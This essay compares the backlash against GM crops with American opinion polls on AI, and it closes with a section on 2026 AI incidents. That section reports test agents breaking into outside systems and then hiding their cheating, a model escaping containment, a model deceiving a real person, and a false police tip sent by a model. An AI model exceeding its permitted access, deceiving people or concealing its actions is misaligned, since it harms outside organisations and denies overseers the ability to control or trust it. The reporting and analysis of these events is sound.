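A few American GM crops were blocked, each time by buyers. Monsanto stopped selling an insect-resistant potato in 2001 after McDonald's and other large customers turned against it. In 2004 it shelved a GM wheat because North American farmers were afraid of losing customers in Europe and Japan. Soybeans and maize were less exposed because much of the harvest goes into animal feed, fuel and industrial ingredients, which shoppers don't see.

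### Did trade interests matter more than protest?

Some writers doubt that the public had much to do with the dispute. *Seeds, food and trade wars* (2004) compares polls in the United States and Europe after the American government threatened to challenge the European halt at the World Trade Organization (WTO). It finds some differences but calls a direct link between public opinion and the case "tenuous". It argues that interest groups on both sides were more likely to be inflaming the conflict while claiming public support.

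A stronger version of this view is that the European rules were protectionist. American farmers lost most of their maize exports to Europe, which suited European maize growers. European chemical companies earned a lot from pesticides that insect-resistant crops might replace, so they had less reason than Monsanto to fight for the technology.

The order of events is hard to reconcile with the view that protectionism drove European opposition to GM crops. Novartis made the first GM maize that Austria banned, and Zeneca, a British company, lost its market for GM tomato paste. Both were European firms that had invested in GM crops. Trade policy also played no part in the supermarket chain Iceland's decision to withdraw GM ingredients.

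Economic interests explain much better where the backlash stopped. Opponents got their way where compliance was cheap for European businesses, but mostly failed where it was expensive. Europe kept importing millions of tonnes of GM soya a year for animal feed because livestock farmers had no affordable substitute. The 2004 labelling rules exempted meat, milk and eggs from animals that had eaten it, so shoppers who refused GM food were eating animals raised on GM feed, usually without knowing it.

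A WTO panel ruled in 2006 that the EU had unduly delayed approvals of GM products. By then approvals had resumed, and the ruling did not lead European supermarkets to stock them. Firms could use trade law to challenge a government's veto, but they had no such way to challenge a supermarket's refusal to sell their products.

### The 2026 law on gene-edited plants

Gene editing makes small, targeted changes to a plant's DNA, often without adding genes from another species. In 2018 the EU's highest court ruled that existing GM law covered it. The European Commission proposed looser rules in 2023, and the dispute that followed involved many of the same veto points as the one in the 1990s.

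The governments voted on 21 April 2026 in the Council of the EU, where national ministers meet. According to the Council's record, Croatia, Hungary, Austria, Romania, Slovenia and Slovakia voted against, and Belgium, Bulgaria and Germany abstained. Inf'OGM's *EU Council approves deregulation of GMOs* reports that the 18 governments in favour represented 66.59% of the EU's population. The law needed 65%, and an abstention has the same effect as a vote against, so an abstention by Portugal, Sweden, Greece or the Czech Republic alone would have blocked it.

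Parliament gave its approval in June, and the law came into force on 16 July 2026. The European Commission says it will apply from 17 July 2028, and until then the old rules still cover gene-edited plants. The law creates two categories:

| | Category 1 | Category 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Which plants | Limited changes that conventional breeding could also have produced | More extensive or complex changes |
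| Before sale | Officials check that the plant qualifies | Risk assessment and authorisation, as for GM crops |
| Labels | On seed, but not on food | On food, as for GM crops |
| Organic farming | Forbidden | Forbidden |

For Category 1 plants, this removes the stage at which governments used to block crops one by one. But the concessions protect much of what the original campaigners won. According to Europe Sun's *EP adopts new genomic techniques for plants to boost innovation*, Parliament insisted that plants engineered to tolerate weedkillers or produce insecticides be excluded from Category 1. Those two traits dominated the first generation of GM crops. Crops with genes from unrelated species also stay under the old law. Regnault-Roger and colleagues add that the EU still has no equivalent route for gene-edited farm animals or microorganisms.

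The biggest political change is in who supports the technology. Agriland's *Rules on new genomic techniques adopted by European Parliament* reports that Copa and Cogeca, the main European farm lobby, called the law a "landmark decision". ISAAA's *Agri-Food Coalition in the EU Welcomes Approval of NGT Regulation* (2026) reports that 30 organisations from across the European food industry support it. Some of the promised plants, such as low-gluten wheat, would also benefit consumers, although it is not yet clear whether European shoppers will buy them.

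Slovakia has sued the European Parliament and the Council, and a group led by a German organic plant breeder has brought a separate case, according to GMWatch's *Slovakia and German plant breeders sue the EU over new GMO rules*. Many opponents of the new rules have a commercial stake in keeping the old ones, because the backlash against GM crops created a market for GM-free food. taz's *Genetisch veränderte Pflanzen* (2026) reports that the German associations fear edited plants will alter varieties that breeders sell as GM-free. ARGE Gentechnik-frei's *Slowakei klagt gegen EU-NGT-Verordnung* (2026), from the group that represents Austria's GM-free food producers, welcomes Slovakia's case and objects to the loss of labels and traceability.

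The European backlash is narrowing but has not ended. A majority of governments no longer tre[at] every altered plant as a GM crop, but all the rules that kept the original GM crops out of European fields remain. A court could still strike down the law, and even if it survives, it may lead to little food being produced. Supermarkets can still refuse edited plants, and the labels on seed will let them demand supplies without any. The lack of labels on food makes another wave of withdrawals less likely, because shoppers are less likely to complain about an ingredient they can't see. But the mixed soya shipments of 1996 also left people unable to tell what they were eating, which was part of the reason they angered Europeans.

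## Public opinion on AI, measured against the historical factors

European supermarkets dropped GM ingredients that gave customers no noticeable benefit. AI differs in that about half of American adults use chatbots, and many say the chatbots help them. Even so, far more Americans have a bad opinion of AI than a good one.

### How negative Americans are

*No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compares five recent surveys that used random samples, and in all of them negative views of AI outnumbered positive ones. Random sampling matters because many online polls let anyone sign up, and their results can be badly wrong. Roser gives the example of an opt-in poll in which 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth. When Pew Research Center put the same question to a panel it had recruited at random, 3% agreed.

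Pew has asked since 2021 whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes people feel more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or both equally. In June 2026, 52% were more concerned and 9% more excited, according to *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026). In 2021 the figures were 37% and 18%, so the ratio of concerned to excited rose from about two to one to more than five to one. Pew worded the 2021 question slightly differently, asking about "artificial intelligence computer programs" and explaining what they were, which may account for a little of the change.

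Almost all of the rise came between 2022 and 2023, when concern rose from 38% to 52%. ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. The national figure has hardly changed since 2023.

The share of people who view AI negatively depends heavily on the answers a pollster offers. ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026) reports a poll in which people could call AI only good or bad for society, and 57% called it bad. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* reports a survey that included a middle answer, and 39% expected AI to affect the country badly. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reports an AP-NORC poll about the speed of AI development.

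| Poll (2026) | Subject of the question | Negative | In between | Positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac, 19–23 March | Harm or good in day-to-day life | 55% | – | 34% |
| Annenberg, 16 June–19 July | Effect on the country over ten years | 39% | 35% | 18% |
| Pew, 22–28 June | More AI in daily life | 52% | 37% | 9% |
| AP-NORC, 24–28 September | Speed of development | 64% (too fast) | About 25% (right) | 8% (too slow) |
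| ABC/Washington Post/Ipsos, 9–13 October | Good or bad for society | 57% | Not offered | 42% |

Wording matters even more for the worst outcomes. In September 2026, Quinnipiac University asked Americans how concerned they were that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival". Roser reports that 38% were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned, and infers that most Americans believe the risk exists. But people can be concerned about something they think very unlikely. In the ABC poll, people rated the risk itself, and 33% called the risk of human extinction high.

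That is a lot of people worried about a hazard that would score as high as possible on dread, but far more worried about more ordinary harms. In the same poll, 73% saw a high risk that AI would hack secure computer systems, 65% that it would eliminate many jobs, and 62% that people would lose the ability to make their own decisions.

### More use without more approval

*Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) found that 49% of American adults used chatbots in February 2026, up from 33% in 2024, and that 24% used them every day. AI did not become more popular as use grew, although it should have if people accept technologies that visibly benefit them. Pew's measure of concern stayed at about half, and Quinnipiac's got worse. *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) reports that the share expecting AI to do more harm than good in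 their daily lives rose by 11 points in the year to March 2026.

Many users do see a benefit. Of all adults, 30% told Pew that chatbots helped their productivity and 5% that chatbots hurt it. Since only about half of adults use chatbots, roughly three in five users think they get more done. People also judge AI more kindly when asked about themselves. In the ABC poll, 50% called AI good for them personally, but only 42% called it good for society. Pew found a similar difference when it asked about the next 20 years:

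| Expected effect of AI (Pew, February 2026) | Negative | Positive |
|---|---|---|
| On society | 40% | 16% |
| On them personally | 31% | 23% |

Many Americans seem to think AI helps them a little and harms everyone else. Public opinion of engineered medicine was nearly the reverse, since people who didn't have diabetes approved of insulin because it helped those who did.

In the Annenberg survey, 54% of people who had not used AI in the past month expected it to affect the country badly, compared with 40% of light users and 29% of heavy users. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for party, age, gender, education, income, race and religion. Having heard a lot about AI made no difference once the researchers accounted for use.

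This supports the benefit hypothesis, but it can't show whether using AI or liking it came first. People who already liked AI may have been the first to try it, just as people who liked new technology were probably the first to read about nanotechnology.

If using AI does improve people's opinion of it, the effect would barely show in national polls. About 35% of all users in the Annenberg survey expected a bad effect, 19 points lower than the share of non-users. Even if using AI caused that entire difference, a 16-point rise in use would lower the national share of pessimists by only about 3 points (0.16 × 19). Growing worry could offset that drop, so rising use alongside flat or falling approval is weaker evidence against the benefit hypothesis than it looks.

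Americans under 50 are twice as likely as older Americans to use ChatGPT, but adults under 30 are the most likely to think AI will be bad for society (48%, compared with 37% of those aged 50 or over). Heavy users are less negative than non-users of the same age, so something other than use is making young adults more negative as a group.

### Why people who use AI still dislike it

Fear of job losses is the most obvious possible source of backlash against AI. In June 2026, 71% of Americans expected AI to reduce the number of jobs in the country over the next 20 years, up from 64% in 2024, and only 5% expected more jobs. In early 2026, 41% of employed people told the Annenberg Public Policy Center that they were worried about losing their own jobs or some of their hours because of AI.

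McClain and Park report how fear for jobs and general concern about AI changed in each age group between 2024 and 2026, which allows a rough test.

| Age | Expect fewer jobs | Change | More concerned than excited | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 61% → 73% | +12 | 39% → 55% | +16 |
| 30–49 | 66% → 74% | +8 | 47% → 51% | +4 |
| 65 and over | 58% → 63% | +5 | 59% → 59% | 0 |
| 50–64 | 69% → 72% | +3 | 56% → 47% | −9 |

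The more an age group's fear for jobs grew, the more its concern about AI grew. Four groups are too few to prove much, and fear for jobs can't explain all of the concern, since people over 65 are the least likely to expect job losses and the most likely to be concerned. But among young adults, fear for jobs could well outweigh the time AI saves them, which would explain why they have turned against a technology they use so much.

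Another explanation is that people think the gains will go to someone else. The ABC poll found that 54% saw a high risk that AI would worsen economic inequality, with similar majorities at every income level. The Quinnipiac University Poll (2025) found that people with higher incomes tended to see AI as a benefit, while others were more inclined to see it as a threat. Both results fit this explanation, but neither is strong evidence for it. Someone can expect AI to widen inequality without thinking companies are keeping the profits, and well-paid people may like AI because it is more useful in their work.

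People may also resent AI because they didn't choose it. Six in ten Americans read the AI summaries at the top of search results, more than use chatbots, and search engines usually show these summaries without asking. Among employed adults, 38% use chatbots for work, but the survey figure doesn't show how many of them would rather not. People who use AI don't necessarily trust it. According to the Quinnipiac University Poll (2026), 51% use AI for research, but only 21% trust what it tells them most or almost all of the time. Refusing to use AI also doesn't protect people from all its effects. In Pew's February survey, 71% thought AI would make their personal information less secure, and a bank or employer can use AI even if its customers or workers don't.

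An experiment could separate these explanations by giving chatbots to a random selection of non-users and following both groups for a year. The polls only compare people who chose whether to use chatbots or whose employers chose for them. On this evidence, fear for jobs is the best-supported explanation, mainly because it rose fastest where concern about AI rose fastest. Lack of choice has the least support.

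Opinion also varies by what AI is used for, much as opinion of genetic engineering differed between insulin and tomatoes. Annenberg's researchers asked respondents about AI's likely effect in 13 areas and subtracted the share who expected harm from the share who expected good.

| Area | Net rating (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Medical research and discoveries | +41 |
| Effectiveness of government services | −7 |
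| Education and skills | −11 |
| Competition with China | −38 |
| Accuracy of online news and information | −39 |
| Jobs | −46 |
| Children's safety online | −50 |
| Privacy and data security | −63 |

Medical research was the only one of the 13 with a positive rating, but this approval didn't extend to patient care. Yam, Kikuchi and Pasquini (2026), in *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare*, found that 60% of Americans were uncomfortable with AI being used for tasks such as diagnosis and treatment, while 30% were comfortable. They were more open to AI when a person would check its work. A cure that AI helps discover still reaches patients through a doctor and a drug regulator, while a diagnosis by AI may seem to leave both out.

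### Whom Americans trust with AI

AI has no advocate with the standing that Jonas Salk and the National Foundation had in 1955. In February 2026, 59% of Americans had little or no confidence that US companies would develop and use AI responsibly, the same as in 2024, and 67% had little or no confidence that the government would regulate it effectively, up from 62%.

Distrust of the government looks milder in another poll. *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (Anderson and Bishop, 2025) reports that 47% of Americans had little or no trust in the United States to regulate AI effectively, while 44% had at least some. Opinion may have worsened in the months between the two surveys, and asking about "the U.S." rather than "the U.S. government" probably also led to more favorable answers.

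Neither political party has gained from this. In the AP-NORC poll of September 2026, 23% trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21% trusted the Republicans more, and 39% said neither could do a good job. Only 31% approved of how President Trump was handling AI.

Despite this distrust, 68% of respondents to the Annenberg survey thought the government had done too little to regulate AI, while 8% thought it had done too much. Many people must therefore want the government to regulate AI even though they don't expect it to write good rules. They may think weak rules are better than none, or they may be complaining about the government's record rather than asking for a particular law.

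It is less clear that distrust causes people to dislike AI. Zhang and Dafoe found no such link in 2018, and the evidence on GM food mostly suggested that dislike of the technology led to distrust.

### Democrats have become the more worried party

Republicans used to be more worried about AI than Democrats. By 2025 the two parties were about equally worried, with 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats more concerned than excited. Pew's release of 16 September 2026, which Roser cites, put Democrats at 56% and Republicans at 49%. The gap opened almost entirely because Democrats grew more worried.

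Seven points is a small difference by the standards of American politics, but other questions divide the parties much more.

| Question (2026) | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited (Pew) | 56% | 49% | 7 |
| Oppose new data centres in their area (Annenberg) | 69% | 54% | 15 |
| AI is bad for society (ABC) | 63% | 47% | 16 |
| High risk of human extinction (ABC) | 40% | 24% | 16 |
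| AI is developing too fast (AP-NORC) | 76% | 54% | 22 |
| Government has done too little to regulate AI (Annenberg) | 80% | 58% | 22 |
| High risk of greater inequality (ABC) | 66% | 36% | 30 |

The parties are furthest apart on inequality, which divided them long before AI. They are closer on what the government should do. AP-NORC found that about eight in ten Americans wanted the government to prioritize protecting workers and keeping AI under human control, with similar support in both parties. Democrats and Republicans disagreed more about the importance of limiting environmental harm and competing with other countries.

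Democrats and Republicans use AI about equally, so differences in experience can't explain the split between them. In summer 2026, the Annenberg Public Policy Center found that 33% of Democrats and 34% of Republicans were heavy users.

The change of president in January 2025 is a better explanation. Between 2024 and 2026, the share of Democrats with little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI rose from 54% to 74%, while among Republicans it fell from 70% to 61%. Democrats also lost confidence in AI companies, and Republicans gained some. People seem to be judging AI partly by who is in charge of it. If so, the split could shrink or reverse under a Democratic president, unless the parties have taken firm opposing positions on AI by then. Kahan's nanotechnology experiment suggests that once people associate a technology with one side, more information may push them further apart.

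### Why data centres became the target

AI runs on computers housed in large buildings called data centres. Gallup's *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area*, published in May 2026, reports that 71% of Americans opposed building an AI data centre where they live. In the same March survey, 53% opposed a local nuclear plant. Opposition to nuclear plants has never gone above 63% since Gallup began asking about them in 2001, even after Fukushima.

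| Building one nearby (Gallup, March 2026) | AI data centre | Nuclear plant |
|---|---|---|
| Strongly oppose | 48% | 34% |
| All opponents | 71% | 53% |
| Strongly favour | 7% | 18% |

Gallup (2026) published the nuclear breakdown in its full results. Dread can't explain the difference, because data centres carry no risk of a meltdown. Half of the opponents of data centres mentioned their use of resources, with 18% each naming water and energy, and another 16% mentioned pollution, including noise. About one in five worried about traffic, crowding or the loss of land, and a similar share worried about higher bills and other costs. Most of the remaining opposition came from concerns about AI itself.

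People's stated reasons aren't always their real ones, but opposition to data centres seems largely separate from opinion of AI. Opposition rose from 49% to 61% between Annenberg's spring and summer surveys, while expectations of AI's effect on the country stayed the same. Annenberg's figures are lower than Gallup's, probably because its respondents could say they neither supported nor opposed a data centre.

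Heavy users of AI were also about as likely to oppose data centres (60%) as people who never used it (64%), and AI use in the spring did not predict opposition in the summer. The benefit hypothesis can explain this. A resident who likes her chatbot can keep using it if the data centre is built in another state, so hosting one brings her noise and perhaps a higher electricity bill but no better chatbot. People who favour a local data centre mostly expect local benefits, with 55% citing jobs as their reason and 13% citing tax revenue.

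The ABC poll found that about two-thirds of Americans opposed building new data centres anywhere in the country, and even more opposed them in their own community. Moving a project to another town therefore won't satisfy most opponents. Gallup calls this opposition a "not in my backyard" attitude, but that label fits nuclear and wind power better, because many people who favour them in general don't want them nearby.

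Worry about the environment seems to affect opposition to data centres more than worry about energy does. Gallup found that 78% of people who worried about the quality of the environment opposed a local data centre, compared with 52% of those who did not. The gap was much smaller for worry about the cost and availability of energy (73% against 65%). Democrats tend to worry more about the environment, which may be why 56% of them were strongly opposed, compared with 39% of Republicans.

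A data centre also gives people who are unhappy about AI something they can stop. Unlike a new chatbot, it usually needs local permission, as a reactor did at Wyhl, and some places have already refused.

### Countries that like AI more

Americans are among the most worried people in the world about AI. *Concern and excitement about AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) found that across 25 countries in 2025, a median of 34% of people were more concerned than excited about AI, and 16% were more excited than concerned. *Americans lead the world in AI anxiety* (Axios, 2025) reports that 50% of Americans were more concerned than excited, a share matched only in Italy, compared with 19% of people in India and 16% in South Korea.

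Two large surveys from September 2026 seem to conflict on public opinion in the rest of the world. *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds* (Chalfant, 2026) reports that in 34 of the 37 countries Gallup polled, more adults had positive than negative feelings about AI. Pew also surveyed 37 countries, and in most of them people were more concerned than excited. Differences in the questions probably explain much of the conflict, since someone can feel positive about AI and still worry about its growing role in daily life. Both surveys found the most worry in richer countries (Diego-Rosell, 2026, *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use*; Lippert, 2026, *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth*).

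Fear for jobs might explain the pattern, because people in richer countries are also more likely to expect AI to destroy jobs (Southern, 2026, *More People Expect AI To Cut Jobs Than Add Them, Pew Finds*). But South Korea is a striking exception. Pew's country figures, published in a Russian news report (АПН, 2026, *Люди по всему миру рассказали, чего они ожидают от ИИ*), allow a close comparison between South Korea and Australia.

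| Pew, spring 2026 | Australia | South Korea |
|---|---|---|
| Expect AI to cut jobs | 76% | 76% |
| Expect a wider gap between rich and poor | 52% | 54% |
| General feeling | 53% more concerned than excited | More people excited (21%) than concerned |

Australians and South Koreans expect the same damage to jobs and equality, but only Australians are mostly worried about AI. Fear for jobs can't explain this difference, though it may explain why young Americans have changed their minds. Wealth can't explain it either, since both countries are rich. South Koreans may expect larger benefits from AI, perhaps because companies there make many of the memory chips it needs, but we can't tell from these figures.

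India's low level of concern has a simpler explanation. Pew Research Center found in 2025 that only 14% of Indians had heard a lot about AI, compared with about half of adults in the United States, Japan, Germany and France. India may resemble the United States in the early days of nanotechnology, when most people were not paying attention to it. Stanford HAI's *Public Opinion* (2026) reports that nervousness about AI rose faster in India between 2024 and 2025 than in any other country surveyed.

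The same Stanford report puts China among the most optimistic countries. This is probably because people in China have seen new technology arrive along with rapidly rising incomes, while many Americans remember factories closing. Inattention is a less likely reason, given how many Chinese companies make and sell AI. Polls from China need more caution than most, because online surveys there tend to miss poorer and rural people, and some respondents may hesitate to criticise a technology their government promotes.

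Trust in the regulator may also matter, though the evidence is thin. According to The News International's *Do people trust China more than the US on AI?* (2026), people in several countries, including Malaysia and Pakistan, trust China more than the United States or the European Union to regulate AI responsibly. This finding is about China's reputation abroad, so it doesn't show whether people in China like AI because they trust their government to control it.

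## What AI accidents and misbehaviour have changed so far

Americans' concern about AI rose sharply after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, though no accident had triggered it, and then levelled out. Several accidents have happened since. If AI follows the pattern of thalidomide, those accidents should have made people more worried and helped to pass a law.

Thalidomide was a focusing event, and political scientists expect such events to affect policy in stages. More people worry about the subject, it gains salience (the weight voters and politicians give it compared with other issues), and legislators then pass a law if somebody has a proposal ready. John Kingdon argued in the 1980s that such opportunities close quickly, so ideas that nobody has worked out in advance are usually not adopted. For example, Congress had argued about liability for oil spills for more than a decade when the tanker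 *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in Alaska in March 1989. Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act 17 months later.

AI safety writers use the term "warning shot" for a focusing event in which AI does visible but limited harm. Many of them hope that a warning shot would persuade governments to act before something worse happens. At a Senate hearing in September 2026, Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, a company that tests AI models for deception, said of that summer's incidents, "These are our warning shots" (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*).

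### Deaths linked to companion chatbots

A companion chatbot plays a character, such as a friend or a romantic partner, and some people talk to the same one for months. Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after long conversations with a chatbot made by Character.AI. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company that October, and other families later brought similar cases. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, who was 16, sued OpenAI over his use of ChatGPT, a general-purpose chatbot.

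The families publicized these deaths, and the press reported their accounts in detail. In September 2025, the Federal Trade Commission demanded information from seven chatbot companies, and parents testified before a Senate subcommittee chaired by Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican. California passed a law on companion chatbots the following month.

Character.AI announced in October 2025 that it would stop under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its chatbots. In January 2026 it agreed to settle lawsuits brought by several families, so no court ruled on whether its product had caused the deaths in those cases. It announced bankruptcy in October 2026, though it is unclear how much the lawsuits contributed.

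This is the clearest case so far in which harm from AI changed what a company sells. But it resembles Cruise's case more than nuclear power's, because the number of Americans using other companies' chatbots kept growing.

### AI models in other people's systems

In July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, announced that an autonomous AI system had broken into its network. Hugging Face didn't know whose system it was. On 21 July OpenAI said its own models were responsible, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). OpenAI had been testing the models' hacking ability and had deliberately reduced their safeguards.

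Chris Painter, president of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, told senators that OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents (copies of a model that carry out tasks on their own) and that roughly 700 of them took part in the break-in. He said the agents had found ways to cheat on the test and then spent days trying to hide it.

OpenAI had also missed a chance to stop the agents. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity on 27 June, but on-call staff decided the test could continue. The agents also got into other outside systems, including one belonging to a Modal Labs customer.

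OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, to search 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that its models had entered three organisations' systems. In the most serious case, Claude reached a database containing several hundred rows of a real company's data. In another, it published harmful software that 15 real systems ran. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had left them connected. Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident in September. Meta and Google also confirmed that their models had entered real companies' systems during tests.

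On 4 August the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, reported the next case, in which Claude Mythos 5 had gone beyond its instructions in 9 of 43 test runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) acknowledges that these actions affected real people and organisations. The institute said it had not previously seen such severe deception of a real person outside a simulation. The American station KRDO reported that the institute had found no evidence of real-world harm.

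OpenAI responded by slowing down its own work. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that in August the company paused training of its most advanced models and moved resources to safety. The Hugging Face breach was one reason. Another, given in OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, was early evidence that a forthcoming model might reach the company's own "critical" threshold for hacking ability. OpenAI paused training again after a research model got out of a restricted training environment on 20 September (TechSpot, *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment*, 2026). That pause ended on 1 October. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, training of its most advanced models now runs without live internet access.

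Anthropic stopped its hacking tests on 23 July, the day it began its review, and later agreed to let METR investigate independently. These steps were burdensome for both companies, but they don't meet the definition of backlash, because the companies acted before public opposition could force them to.

Politicians reacted quickly. *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) describes a bill that would let the government shut down or restrict risky models. The bill appeared within two days of OpenAI's announcement, so its sponsors had probably been working on it already, as Kefauver had on his drug bill before the thalidomide story broke. In August, 51 House Democrats signed letters demanding answers from OpenAI and Anthropic (Stanciuc, 2026, *House Democrats want answers from OpenAI and Anthropic*). By September, senators from both parties were also questioning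 OpenAI (ABC News, 2026, *Senators from both parties question OpenAI*).

Hawley, who had heard from the bereaved parents a year earlier, also chaired the September 2026 hearing on AI agents. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declined to appear. Hawley argued that AI companies should pay for the damage their systems cause. The day before the hearing, an advocacy group had sued OpenAI, asking a California court to bar the company's agents from entering other people's computers without permission. By early December, Congress had passed no law in response to the break-ins.

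### The false murder tip

On 18 July, a Claude model sent a false tip about an unsolved murder through a website run by the Philadelphia police. It wrote, "I may have information regarding this case" (ABC News, *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*, 2026). *Anthropic AI Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that the tip didn't seem to have diverted police resources, but that Anthropic took more than two months to discover it. The company told the police about the tip on 7 October, 81 days after the model sent it (CBS News, *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI*, 2026).

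Two days later, Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), a report on this and similar cases, some of which involved federal, state or local government websites. The report describes their impact as minimal and the behaviour as much less serious than the break-ins, but doesn't name the organisations involved. The police issued their own statement the same day, and national news outlets reported on it. The police were furious that nobody had told them for months, according to Landymore (2026), in *Police Furious After an Anthropic AI Model Submitted a Bogus Tip*.

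Anthropic briefed the White House, and police officials met its representatives. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic also cut off live web access for its internal evaluations. This case has not led to a new law either.

### Did the incidents change public opinion?

The main national polls can't show whether public opinion on AI changed after OpenAI's announcement on 21 July 2026, because they don't allow a comparison of answers to the same question before and after it. Pew's 2026 figure for concern about AI comes from late June, and Annenberg finished its summer survey on 19 July. The AP-NORC and ABC polls came afterwards, in September and October, but used different questions.

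Comparing different polls would be misleading. In a September AP-NORC poll, 64% of adults thought AI development was too fast, but in another September poll, described in *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026), only half of registered voters did. If one of these polls had come out in June, the difference would have looked like a large effect of the break-ins.

Polls would easily detect a shift in opinion about AI as large as the 15-point drop in support for new nuclear plants after Three Mile Island, because chance alone rarely produces a difference of more than about four points between two polls of 1,000 people. They could have missed a small or brief change.

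The evidence on how much voters care about AI is slightly better. In Gold's poll, taken two months after the Hugging Face breach, AI came last of 13 issues that voters said they cared about. The poll's sponsor, a new group founded by Alex Bores, a politician who campaigns for AI regulation, had no obvious reason to make the subject look unimportant. More voters may have cared about AI than before, but not enough to lift it above any other issue on the list.

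### The forecasts from Three Mile Island

A 2022 essay used the Three Mile Island accident to try to predict how Americans would respond to an AI warning shot. It gave a probability for each lesson but cautioned that a single accident was weak evidence.

| Forecast | Author's confidence | Result so far |
|---|---|---|
| A warning shot can change public opinion quickly and strongly | 95% | No change shown |
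| Earlier debate, news coverage and distrust matter more than the size of the harm | 90% | Some support, from the false tip |
| Confusion can hide the danger beforehand but increase fear afterwards | 50% | Not shown |
| Advocates achieve more as part of a broad coalition | 85% | Not yet tested |
| New laws will probably be ineffective, and companies may do better by regulating themselves | 80% | Companies acted first; no new federal law to judge |

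The first forecast is only that a warning shot *can* change opinion, which is hard to refute. The second has held up best. Anthropic considered the false tip far less serious than the break-ins, yet it drew national coverage and an angry response from a big-city police force. A false murder tip is easier to understand than a break-in during a cybersecurity test. Without a count of news stories, though, it is unclear whether the tip received more attention than the break-ins.

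It is also too early to conclude that self-regulation works better than law. OpenAI had a second escape about a month after announcing its first pause. When Anthropic recreated one of the incidents in a simulation, two newer models still took harmful actions in roughly 30% of runs, down from about 80% for Claude Mythos 5.

The essay also argued that major legislation was unlikely without a warning shot. This was too pessimistic, at least outside Congress, because the European Union and California had both passed laws covering the most capable models before the 2026 break-ins.

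An early 2025 article in Just Security went further, warning that one large AI disaster could turn the public against the technology and bring heavy regulation, as it argued Three Mile Island and Chernobyl had done for nuclear power. None of the 2026 incidents was on that scale, so they don't test this prediction.

### When a company reports its own accident

Thomas Birkland, who studied how disasters change policy, defined a focusing event partly as one that the public and policymakers learn of at almost the same time. Officials then have to respond while people are watching. A company that discovers its own accident can investigate, prepare a list of remedies and choose a disclosure date before anyone else knows. Anthropic took a week to publish its first three incidents, which is fast, but by then it had stopped the tests and could explain what it planned to change.

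The company involved also gives the first explanation of an incident. In July, Anthropic described its incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models' conduct. In September, after more thorough tests, it withdrew that explanation and concluded that the models had been reckless and had reasoned in a biased way about whether their surroundings were real. Anthropic deserves credit for correcting itself in public, but people who read only the July story would have seen only the milder explanation.

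These accidents were also nearly invisible. The two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach in July hadn't noticed the intrusions. No one had to leave home, and television crews had little to film. The false tip suggests how much an outside source can add to a company's account, since the police identified the place and the murder case, which Anthropic's report had left out.

Self-reporting can contain the damage from an incident, but it can also spread it to other companies. Waymo was free to carry on after Cruise's accident. OpenAI's announcement, however, led Anthropic to look for problems of its own, and it found some, though it was careful to list how they differed from OpenAI's. People could take the disclosures as a sign that the companies were being responsible or that none of them had control of its models, and no poll shows which interpretation was more common.

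Most incidents may stay unknown. At the September hearing, Senator Andy Kim worried that many never become public. Anthropic's first search missed an incident from January, which supports his concern. In a follow-up letter, the Office of Rep. Casar, a Texas Democrat, complained that Anthropic hadn't answered whether anyone had noticed unusual activity before 23 July. In *How Congress Should Investigate Threat from Rogue AI Agents*, Toh (2026) wants Congress to examine the wider failures behind the incidents, with a view to regulation. An official inquiry could also revive public attention, as the one into Three Mile Island did.

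### Why children's deaths moved lawmakers

One explanation from psychology is the identifiable victim effect, the tendency to care more about one named person than about a statistic, but the evidence for it is too mixed to rely on heavily. In a well-known 2007 experiment, people gave more than twice as much to help a named girl as to help millions of hungry people described in figures. A larger repeat of the experiment in 2023 found no such effect.

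Political reasons seem more convincing. A mother describing her son's death was telling senators about harm that had already happened, while Hobbhahn was asking them to accept a forecast, because the worst harm he was warning about hadn't happened. Lawmakers were also used to restricting what companies may offer children, and an age limit is easy to explain. Many Americans already thought that social media had hurt children, so the deaths confirmed an existing suspicion. Accidents also did the most damage to nuclear power and GM food when they confirmed what people already suspected.

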